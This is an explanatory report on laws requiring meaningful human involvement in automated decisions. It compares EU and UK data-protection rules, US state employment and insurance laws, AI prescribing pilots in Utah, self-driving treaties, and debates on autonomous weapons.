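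The remaining two concern how earlier steps affect later ones. Early automation can close off outcomes before any person is involved. A recruiter who carefully interviews twenty people has no influence over the 480 whom the software screened out. The law's focus on the last step may also distract from earlier choices that matter more, such as which past employees the vendor used as examples of success. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can derive clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic systems.

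Part of the objection no longer holds, because after SCHUFA a court can treat an earlier step as the decision if the later one depends on it heavily. Applicants whom the filter rejects have a straightforward claim, since no person was involved in their rejection. A tool that only ranks applicants is a harder case. If the recruiter stops reading at number fifty, the applicant in 212th place misses out on the job, although neither the software nor the recruiter decided to reject them. A court could treat the ranking as a decision on which the recruiter drew strongly, but the wording of Article 22 does not settle the point.

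### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since February 2026. Article 22A resolves the dispute about nominal involvement by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. This partly addresses Binns and Veale's argument, because it directs attention to what fed into the decision as well as to the person at the end of the process.

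The Act then relaxes the ban for ordinary personal data. An organisation may take a significant decision by software alone on almost any of the usual legal grounds for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. The main ban still applies to sensitive data unless the organisation has explicit consent or a legal basis that combines necessity with substantial public interest. A British employer could therefore let a ranking tool reject applicants on its own, as long as it kept health and similar data out of the decision.

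In the UK, safeguards still apply to every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Adding a human frees an EU employer from a ban, but it frees a UK employer using ordinary data only from these safeguards. The UK employer therefore has less reason to stage a sham review, but also less reason to have anyone look at the case before sending a rejection.

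The Act does not fix what counts as "meaningful" involvement, and ministers may make regulations specifying kinds that do or do not qualify. In more concrete guidance written under the old Article 22, the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advised that reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, weigh and interpret it, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The regulator also warned that automation bias, or a system that reviewers cannot interpret, could turn a decision meant to have human input into a solely automated one. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) calls for human control at the stages where it matters and human validation of high-risk decisions. Crick is chief scientific adviser at the department that publishes the playbook, though he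 writes in a personal capacity.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a stricter view of what a reviewer needs. According to Crick, it concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. This standard goes beyond authority and competence because it directly addresses automation bias, and few existing arrangements would meet it. A recruiter who sees a score of 31 before opening the CV, for example, has already lost some independence. The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body. These proposals to the government have not changed the law.

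Crick adds a condition from engineering, that the reviewer must have real permission and practical power to act within the time available. He also points out that the affected person may not know that AI influenced the outcome. The 2025 Act's safeguards address this only where the decision is solely automated. An applicant whose employer claims meaningful human involvement gets no notice under them, and so may never learn that the employer made a claim that could be tested.

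### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The EU is considering a change similar to the UK's, but smaller. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the part that would amend the GDPR has not become law, unlike the part on AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would turn Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of circumstances that permit them, and would let an organisation rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

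The second change would have more practical effect. If an online lender's staff could assess each application in two days, their availability would count against full automation on the strict reading of "necessary". Under the proposal it would not matter. The Commission's explanatory recital, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, adds that an organisation should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated systems. This compares automated systems only with each other, not with a human decision-maker. The customer could still ask for human intervention afterwards, because the proposal would not change that safeguard.

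The change has some merit. A person could in principle take almost any decision, so under a very strict test of necessity the contract exception would hardly ever apply. Some customers would also rather have an answer in seconds. The objection is that the company designs the service and so can make automation necessary. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because the business model depends on it. The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in February 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, with limited exceptions, and to clarify when automation is necessary for a contract.

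The Council, which represents the member states, deleted the amendment and the recital in its draft of February 2026, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* notes with approval. By June the Council had restored part of what it deleted. A recital in its draft mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, except under specific conditions. The recital also keeps the Commission's central point on contracts, that the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent" an organisation from automating. A company could cite this in court as a guide to the meaning of "necessary".

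The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) both report the deal without mentioning Article 22, and concentrate on AI training, cookies and the definition of personal data. The June recital shows which way the governments were leaning, but the October text may treat the article differently.

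The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Rudl reports that it should do so in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only then. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* on the tracking site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports an assessment by noyb, activist Max Schrems's privacy group, that most members of the centre-right European People's Party tend to favour looser digital rules, the centre-left has defended the status quo, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the changes. Noyb campaigns against the package, so its reading of the votes may not be neutral. Until the institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies as currently worded and as the Court has interpreted it.

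## US state laws that require human review in employment, insurance and other decisions

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, so whether an American can insist on a human decision depends on the state and the type of decision. Colorado and California both have rules on automated employment decisions that take effect in 2027. California's rules, which are part of its privacy regulations, don't apply to an employer whose human reviewer does the job properly. Colorado's usually still apply to such an employer, which can avoid them only by proving what the reviewer did.

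The warehouse example from the first section can test the employment laws below. Suppose that in late 2027, when all of them should apply, the software gives a worker a low productivity score and recommends dismissal. A supervisor who has the power to refuse looks at the score and approves the recommendation within one minute. The worker's scanner had been failing for weeks, but nobody checked it.

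### Colorado: a score that the decision-maker has seen

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the state Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. The law replaced a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. It applies to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits made on or after 1 January 2027.

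To fall under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, software must "materially influence" a decision. Its output does this if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Clerical uses do not count, nor do tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to read.

This test does not depend on whether a human made the final decision. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the Act has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews. The firm adds that an output will nearly always count as more than trivial, because an employer would have no reason to use a tool whose output was trivial.

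Influence is harder to prove than to define, because an outsider cannot see how much weight a manager gave to a score. The rules that the attorney general's Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026 therefore presume that a software-generated score, rank or recommendation about a person materially influenced the outcome if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The recruiting consultant Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*.

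An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who made the decision independently analysed substantial information other than the output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. It can also point to a decision that went against the output. In the rules' hiring example, the presumption still applies when a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that work. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

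According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output also counts as an influence if it makes the decision without meaningful human involvement, or if it filters or narrows the information that the decision-maker considers. The second criterion matters when a manager interviews only the high scorers, because careful interviews don't help applicants the manager never met.

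Business groups objected to the presumption in the October draft, which applied when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the final decision agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this confused correlation with causation. The presumption would cover a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently, so it would apply more often as tools became more accurate. Crenshaw also argued that it would remove the incentive to have a human review at all. At the public hearing on 26 October, some speakers wanted a test of actual reliance, while others supported the presumption, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

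In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, seeing the score is enough and agreement with it no longer appears as a condition, so the trigger is simpler and probably wider. Crenshaw's point about incentives is only partly right, because an employer whose managers do independent work and record it can still escape the Act's duties. The incentive disappears for employers whose managers only click through, which seems to be the intention. The presumption is harder on a small firm whose manager reviews every case thoroughly but keeps no notes, since its records look the same as those of a firm that reviews nothing. The presumption may go beyond the statute, which requires that an output affect the outcome, but the Act also expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions about when that happens.

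The wording may also benefit employers that use a better order of work, in which supervisors record their own assessment and decide before they see the score. Those employers have not reviewed the score "before or during" the decision.

The presumption applies because the supervisor in the warehouse saw the score. The employer can show that the supervisor had authority to refuse, but one minute is too short to independently analyze anything else. Staney observes that companies bought these tools to help recruiters work faster, and that Colorado now treats that speed as evidence.

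### What the dismissed worker can ask for in Colorado

The Act does not stop the dismissal, because Colorado does not require anyone to review the case first. The employer must give general notice that it uses the software. Within 30 days of the dismissal, it must describe the decision in plain language, explain the software's part in it and tell the worker about their rights. The worker can then ask for the personal data behind the decision, correct factual errors and request "meaningful human review". The right to correction does not cover the score itself, but it presumably covers the scanner records used to calculate it.

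Under the statute, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider "relevant, available primary evidence". They must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The statute forbids them to "default to the system output", an unusual attempt to legislate directly against automation bias. Crenshaw told the department that the statute requires only a trained individual with authority to override. That description omits the requirements to consider evidence, understand the output and not default to it, which a one-minute review would fail to meet.

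According to Staney, the adopted rules require the employer to confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft, also required, where feasible, a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. Management could not steer the reviewer or retaliate against them, and the written reasons had to address the evidence in the particular case. The department revised the draft twice before adopting it, so these conditions may have changed.

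Two examples in the August draft show how much the review depends on what the affected person writes in the request. In one, software predicts that a tenant will not pay rent, partly from a record of lease violations, and the landlord declines to renew the lease. The tenant replies with proof that investigators had cleared them of some of the violations. The reviewer must consider this proof because the software never had it. In the other, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but need not examine the underlying evidence.

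If a warehouse worker asks for review and says only that their score is wrong, the reviewer might audit the software and find that it correctly counted the scans it received. If the worker says that the scanner kept failing and attaches the repair tickets, the reviewer has to read the tickets. The right to see the data before requesting review matters because a worker may not know that the scanner was the problem until they see hours of apparent idleness in the records.

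The employer can refuse a review that would not be "commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act does not define. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, the adopted rules list factors for deciding this, including the potential harm, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified staff. A company must support a refusal with specific evidence. The August draft also presumed that review was reasonable when the person faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Its examples concerned housing, and an employer could argue that a dismissal is reversible because the worker can find another job.

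Even so, an employer would struggle to show that it could not afford an hour of review for one worker's file. A company that rejects 40,000 applicants through automated screening has a stronger cost argument. A cost exception therefore tends to protect the companies that automate the most decisions.

### California's privacy regulations: a real reviewer takes the case outside

California's regulations under its Consumer Privacy Act also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover only software that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on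 that analysis.

The warehouse supervisor meets the last condition and perhaps the first, but almost certainly fails the second because they looked only at the score, so the regulations would treat the dismissal as one without human involvement. The European guidelines treat a token reviewer similarly.

The regulations are also limited to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A small warehouse company that meets none of these criteria could let software dismiss its staff without breaching the regulations. Colorado's Act has no such thresholds and also covers nonprofit organisations.

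A covered employer must tell workers in advance how it uses the software and explain on request how the software produced its output. It must also let them opt out, unless an exception applies. According to National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*, one exception is for a business that offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Two others cover tools used only to assess ability in hiring and tools used only to allocate work or set pay, if the tools work for their purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

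Neither of those two exceptions covers dismissals, so the warehouse must offer its workers an opt-out or an appeal. Most employers will probably choose the appeal, since an opt-out would mean running a second evaluation process for anyone who asked. Dismissed workers would then get a human reviewer after the decision, much as in Colorado. Job applicants are worse off, because a company can let software reject them with no human involved and offer neither an opt-out nor an appeal, as long as the tool meets the conditions of the hiring exception.

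If the supervisor had spent half an hour on the worker's file, the regulations would not apply and the worker would have no right to appeal under them. This gives employers equally strong reasons to provide proper review and to claim that they do. The state's attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency can test such claims. Fines for 2025–2026 run up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional.

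### The No Robo Bosses Act and the word "primarily"

SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, is the only one of these three laws that makes human review a condition of the dismissal itself. It forbids employers to rely "solely" on software when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a reviewer must corroborate the output.

The warehouse operator would argue that it did not rely solely on the software, because a supervisor made the decision. A court might not treat a one-minute approval as a decision. Even if the court did, the operator would still have relied primarily on the score, because the supervisor considered nothing else. The operator would then have needed a reviewer to corroborate the score, which requires more than looking at it.

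The employer's position would improve if the supervisor spent the minute opening a second screen, which shows that the worker scanned 412 items against a quota of 600. The employer could then say that the reviewer checked the data behind the output, as the Act allows. But this option lets reviewers check a machine with its own data. As the first section noted, such a check may catch a miscalculation but will probably miss a faulty scanner. Colorado's requirement of "primary evidence" is better on paper, though its draft credit card example would have allowed a similar shortcut.

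The Act does not define "primarily relies", and the phrase can be read in at least two ways. Suppose the software flags 50 of a company's 1,000 workers, and a supervisor reads all 50 files and dismisses five people. If the phrase refers to the weight of the evidence in each case, the employer relied mainly on the files. If it also covers how the case arose, the software was decisive, because the supervisor never considered dismissing the other 950. The first reading seems more natural, but it would leave the five workers without the Act's guarantee of corroboration. Colorado resolves the same uncertainty about influence by making the employer produce the evidence.

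SB 947 is also narrower than its predecessor, SB 7, which would have required notices about automated systems across a much wider range of employment decisions. Employers' groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 7 as a costly burden that would reach routine software. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, he similarly objected to requiring notices from businesses that use even harmless tools and to overly broad restrictions on employers. He also wanted to see the effect of the new privacy regulations first.

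The objection to the notices has some merit, since workers who receive one for every scheduling program will soon stop reading them. It is a much weaker argument against reviewing dismissals, which are less frequent and do more harm when wrong. SB 947 largely follows this distinction by focusing on discipline and dismissal.

### Health insurance: only a clinician may refuse

Some state lawmakers have specified who must make certain health insurance decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. It bars the software from denying, delaying or changing care on that ground and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, who must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.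 Washington's bill 5395 also allows only clinicians to issue denials.

SB 1120 avoids the argument over "solely" and "primarily" because it bars software from issuing a refusal, however much or little the insurer relies on it. It deliberately requires human review only for refusals, so software can still approve a scan in seconds, which helps the patient. The reviewer is also a clinician who, unlike a warehouse supervisor, can lose a professional licence. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and journalists have documented insurers' doctors spending seconds on a case.

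Federal rules apply a similar standard to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits to older and disabled people. Since January 2024, these plans have had to judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with appropriate expertise must review the case. Guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, allows software to assist, but a plan may not stop paying for nursing-home care merely because an algorithm predicted that the patient would be ready to leave by a certain day.

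State insurance laws such as SB 1120 generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to employers that pay for their staff's health care from their own funds. A patient's protection can therefore depend on how their employer finances its health plan, which few patients know.

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers insurance and health care but exempts much of both. It exempts organisations subject to federal health privacy law, including health insurers. That exemption does not apply to employment decisions and applies only partly to decisions on financial assistance. The Act also treats insurers subject to Colorado's earlier law on insurance algorithms as compliant in their insurance business. A separate Colorado law on AI in health-coverage decisions, HB 26-1139, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review.

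| Law and start date | Trigger | What the reviewer must do | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189, 1 January 2027 | Software materially influences a decision; the rules presume this if the employer saw the score | Reconsider on request after an adverse decision, using primary evidence | State attorney general only |
| California privacy regulations, 1 January 2027 | Software decides without human involvement | Hear an appeal, if the employer offers one in place of an opt-out | State attorney general and privacy agency |
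| California SB 947, 1 July 2027 | Employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output before the employer uses it | Normally the Labor Commissioner, as for other state employment law |
| California SB 1120, January 2025 | Insurer uses software to judge medical necessity | Decide personally, as a qualified clinician, before any refusal | State health-plan and insurance regulators |
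| Medicare Advantage rules, January 2024 | Plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary | Review the individual case with relevant expertise | CMS |

### Colorado's single enforcer and the federal challenge

Of these laws, Colorado's has the weakest enforcement for now. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and it gives the dismissed worker no new right to sue. If a company can still correct a violation, the attorney general must first give it 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement ends in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the Act would need four-tenths of a full-time post. According to Crenshaw, who wanted a firmer commitment, the department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. A worker who suspects discrimination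 can still sue under other laws, and complying with the Act is not a defence.

Even this enforcement is on hold because Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in federal court. The court has barred the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block it. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request, and might never make it. The rules still need a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication, and become final 20 days after that. The Act takes effect on 1 January regardless, but the attorney general is its only enforcer, so nobody can act on a breach while the order is in force.

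In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overturning one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Trump criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name in the order, on the grounds that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI systems to give false answers. SB 26-189 has since removed that ban but kept duties such as notice, correction and human review, to which the criticism does not obviously apply.

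## Older rules that assume a human: driving, prescribing and the use of force

The state laws in the previous section regulate software on purpose. Some older rules keep a person in the loop because only people could do the job when legislators wrote them. A traffic treaty requires a "driver", and a drug law requires a "practitioner". These rules are de facto mandates that block full automation until a government amends them, interprets the key word more broadly or agrees not to enforce them.

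### Driving

Article 8 of the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic provides that "every vehicle or combination of vehicles proceeding as a unit shall have a driver". The 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* has almost the same rule, that "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver". Both treaties define a driver as a person and require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. The treaties bind countries, not carmakers, so a country that allowed empty cars on its roads risked breaching them.

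The United States belongs only to the 1949 convention, and it has relied on interpretation. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in 2014 that automated cars probably satisfied the treaty if a human could intervene in their operation. In 2016 the federal road safety agency told Google that it would treat the software as the "driver" for several American vehicle safety standards. Interpretation was not enough for every standard, because one required a brake that the driver works by foot.

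The parties to the 1968 convention amended their treaty instead, in two steps. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014) records the proposal for the first, which dealt with systems that control some of the car's behaviour in place of the driver. The amendment, in force since 2016, accepts such systems if they meet international vehicle standards or if the driver can override them or switch them off. It still assumed that someone was at the wheel.

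The second amendment, Article 34bis, removed that assumption. It took effect in July 2022 and treats the driver requirement as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. Under the definitions printed in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2021), the system must exercise "dynamic control", which covers steering, speed, watching the road, responding to events and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination, so the passenger still does that, as in Crootof and colleagues' elevator example.

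The amendment is a legal fiction, since it keeps the rule that every vehicle has a driver but has countries treat automated vehicles as meeting it. This made agreement easier. According to the United Nations memorandum on the proposal, countries could allow automated driving under conditions acceptable to them, and a country that disliked the idea did not have to change anything. However, the convention also gives drivers other duties, such as stopping after an accident and helping the injured, and the amendment does not provide anyone to perform them. National law has to assign those duties and settle who pays for a crash.

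The fiction applies only in countries that have passed the necessary rules, so a party to the 1968 convention with no law on automated driving still has the original driver requirement. Germany's 2021 law allows cars without a driver in approved areas, but requires a "technical supervisor" who can shut the vehicle down remotely. This moves the human from the driving seat to a control room, and from being in the loop to being on the loop. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge", who must be ready to take over when the car asks, from journeys without one, for which a licensed operator is responsible. The British government planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

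In the United States, each state decides whether a car may drive with no one inside. Arizona and Texas allow it. New York has been the best-known holdout, with a traffic law that requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. When New York City let the robotaxi company Waymo test there in August 2025, a trained specialist had to sit behind the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside the city, but dropped the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature.

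### Prescribing

American law keeps a professional in the loop through licensing. State statutes reserve prescribing for doctors and certain other licensed professionals, and anyone else who prescribes is practising medicine without a licence. Under federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". As Crootof and colleagues point out, a program that recommends a drug needs a human to prescribe it, because software has no licence.

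Utah can suspend its own part of this barrier for companies that want to test AI services. A 2024 law lets state officials sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", in which the state agrees not to enforce specified rules against a company during its test. In January 2026 Utah used such an agreement to let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery*, the statutes that Utah relaxed assume that only licensed humans can prescribe.

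Dinsmore & Shohl's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2026) describes how a renewal works. The system checks the patient's identity and that they are in Utah. A chatbot then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and whether the patient has been taking the drug. If the software finds a problem, it passes the case to a clinician. Otherwise it sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy, for a fee of $4. The programme began with about 190 common drugs, including blood pressure and diabetes medicines. It excludes controlled substances, and the software may not start a patient on a new drug.

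The agreement removes the human in stages. A physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they go out. After that, the software may approve renewals in the class by itself, and physicians check about 10% of them. The pilot was still in the first stage in April 2026, when most members of the state's medical licensing board asked for its suspension, objecting that nobody had consulted them. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused, citing physicians' review of every decision as proof that the pilot was safe. This was a weak answer to the board, since the purpose of the pilot was to stop reviewing every decision.

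TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results that Utah later released from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. Without a reviewer, that 9% would have gone out anyway, though some of the requests for information may have been routine caution. The 91% is also hard to interpret, because the reviewers relied on information the software had gathered and already knew its recommendation. The figures also don't compare the software with ordinary practice, in which a busy doctor may approve a refill request in seconds.

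The state went further on 5 October 2026, when it announced three more pilots. One lets the company Nolla Health write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks each prescription for the first 100 patients before the pharmacy receives it. The next 400 patients get their prescriptions straight from the software, and the physician reviews these once a week. After that, the physician checks a monthly sample of at least 10%. On Baum and Laux's test, the physician can at first stop a bad prescription from reaching the pharmacy, but later can only review past cases to improve the system.

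Each Nolla prescription still carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. The name presumably helps the prescription pass through a pharmacy system that expects one, but adding it does nothing to check the treatment. It also makes the clinician an obvious person to blame if a patient has a bad reaction.

Utah can waive only its own law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene. A company in the pilot depends on the agency's restraint, which a later administration could end without changing any law. A company in a state with no such programme has neither a state waiver nor the agency's restraint to rely on.

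Waivers have an advantage over permanent changes in the law because the state can collect results and withdraw permission. HealthDay reports that Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list after the board's protest, and that Nolla met the board before its launch. The risk is what Michelle Mello of Stanford calls "scope creep", in which a system's maker may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny once officials have accepted it.

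### Whether the law of armed conflict already requires human judgement

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. No treaty specifically covers these weapons, but the general law of armed conflict applies to them. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether these rules also require a human to make the decision to attack.

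The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the laws of war implicitly require human judgment. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so someone has to judge the balance for each attack. A 1977 treaty places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which its drafters surely took to mean people. Others base the same conclusion on the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule applies.

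The reply is that these rules govern the effects of an attack and leave open who or what decides. On this view, nobody has broken a rule if a weapon strikes only what a commander could lawfully have struck. Under the more cautious position in the US military's law of war manual, the duties fall on people, not weapons, so the commander who launches the weapon must be satisfied that its use will be lawful, but the weapon does not have to make a legal judgement.

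Suppose a commander launches a munition that circles over open farmland for three hours and attacks any vehicle there that emits a certain radar signal. Two hours after launch, a radar vehicle parks beside a clinic, and the munition strikes it. Asaro's argument implies that nobody judged whether this attack was proportionate. In the American view, the commander judged this at launch by choosing the area, the duration and the type of target, and the attack was lawful if that judgment was reasonable.

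The main disagreement is about how far in advance a person can make the judgement. The American view is plausible for a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but less so as the weapon covers more ground for longer, because the commander knows less about what it will hit. Asaro's argument, by contrast, may prohibit too much. Taken strictly, it would seem to condemn every landmine, since a mine also strikes without a human judging the individual case, yet governments thought they needed separate treaties to restrict mines. The two sides would also disagree about a machine that harmed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Those who look only at effects would prefer that machine, and might even consider it obligatory as a feasible precaution.

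### Directive 3000.09 and nuclear weapons

The US Department of Defense sets American policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. An officer who switches on a missile defence system and lets it fire at incoming rockets has exercised judgement over the use of force, though not over any particular shot. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. It does require testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior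 officials. Allies also use the word "appropriate", which leaves the amount of human involvement to the military. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", and a review every year. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a person on the loop.

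The military's targeting doctrine has moved in the same direction. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision, approved in April 2026, that expects systems in which a human initiates the action to give way to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present.

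In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. This is firmer than the directive because it requires people to act, not just to have a chance to exercise judgement. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and the quoted principle covers only carrying out the president's decision. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had promised a human in the loop for actions critical to both "informing and executing" that decision. The difference matters if an early-warning program wrongly reports incoming missiles. People would still have to carry out the launch, but the false report might have prompted the order.

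### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its group of government experts adopted a report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report sets out elements of a possible instrument but does not settle whether it would be binding. Campaigners wanted the convention's review conference in November to turn those elements into a treaty quickly. In a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous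 weapons and regulate others.

The conference ended early on 21 November without that mandate. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Decisions need consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block the mandate. The countries agreed to keep working towards possible rules, binding or not, by 2028.

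### Software that recommends targets

Even a successful treaty might not cover some of the most consequential software. The negotiations have the same narrow focus as the Red Cross's "critical functions", so a program that only recommends targets does not count as an autonomous weapon as long as a person selects them, however little thought the person gives the choice.

The Israeli military's Lavender and Gospel systems are the usual examples. Journalists have reported that Lavender listed suspected militants in Gaza and that Gospel proposed buildings and other military objectives. Prompt Media, like many commentators, warns against confusing them with autonomous weapons, because people approved the strikes. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, citing intelligence officers, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a Lavender target before authorising a strike, mainly to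 confirm that the person was male. The military disputed the account and said its systems were tools for analysts. If the report is accurate, the approval was close to rubber-stamping, yet it was enough to keep the process outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

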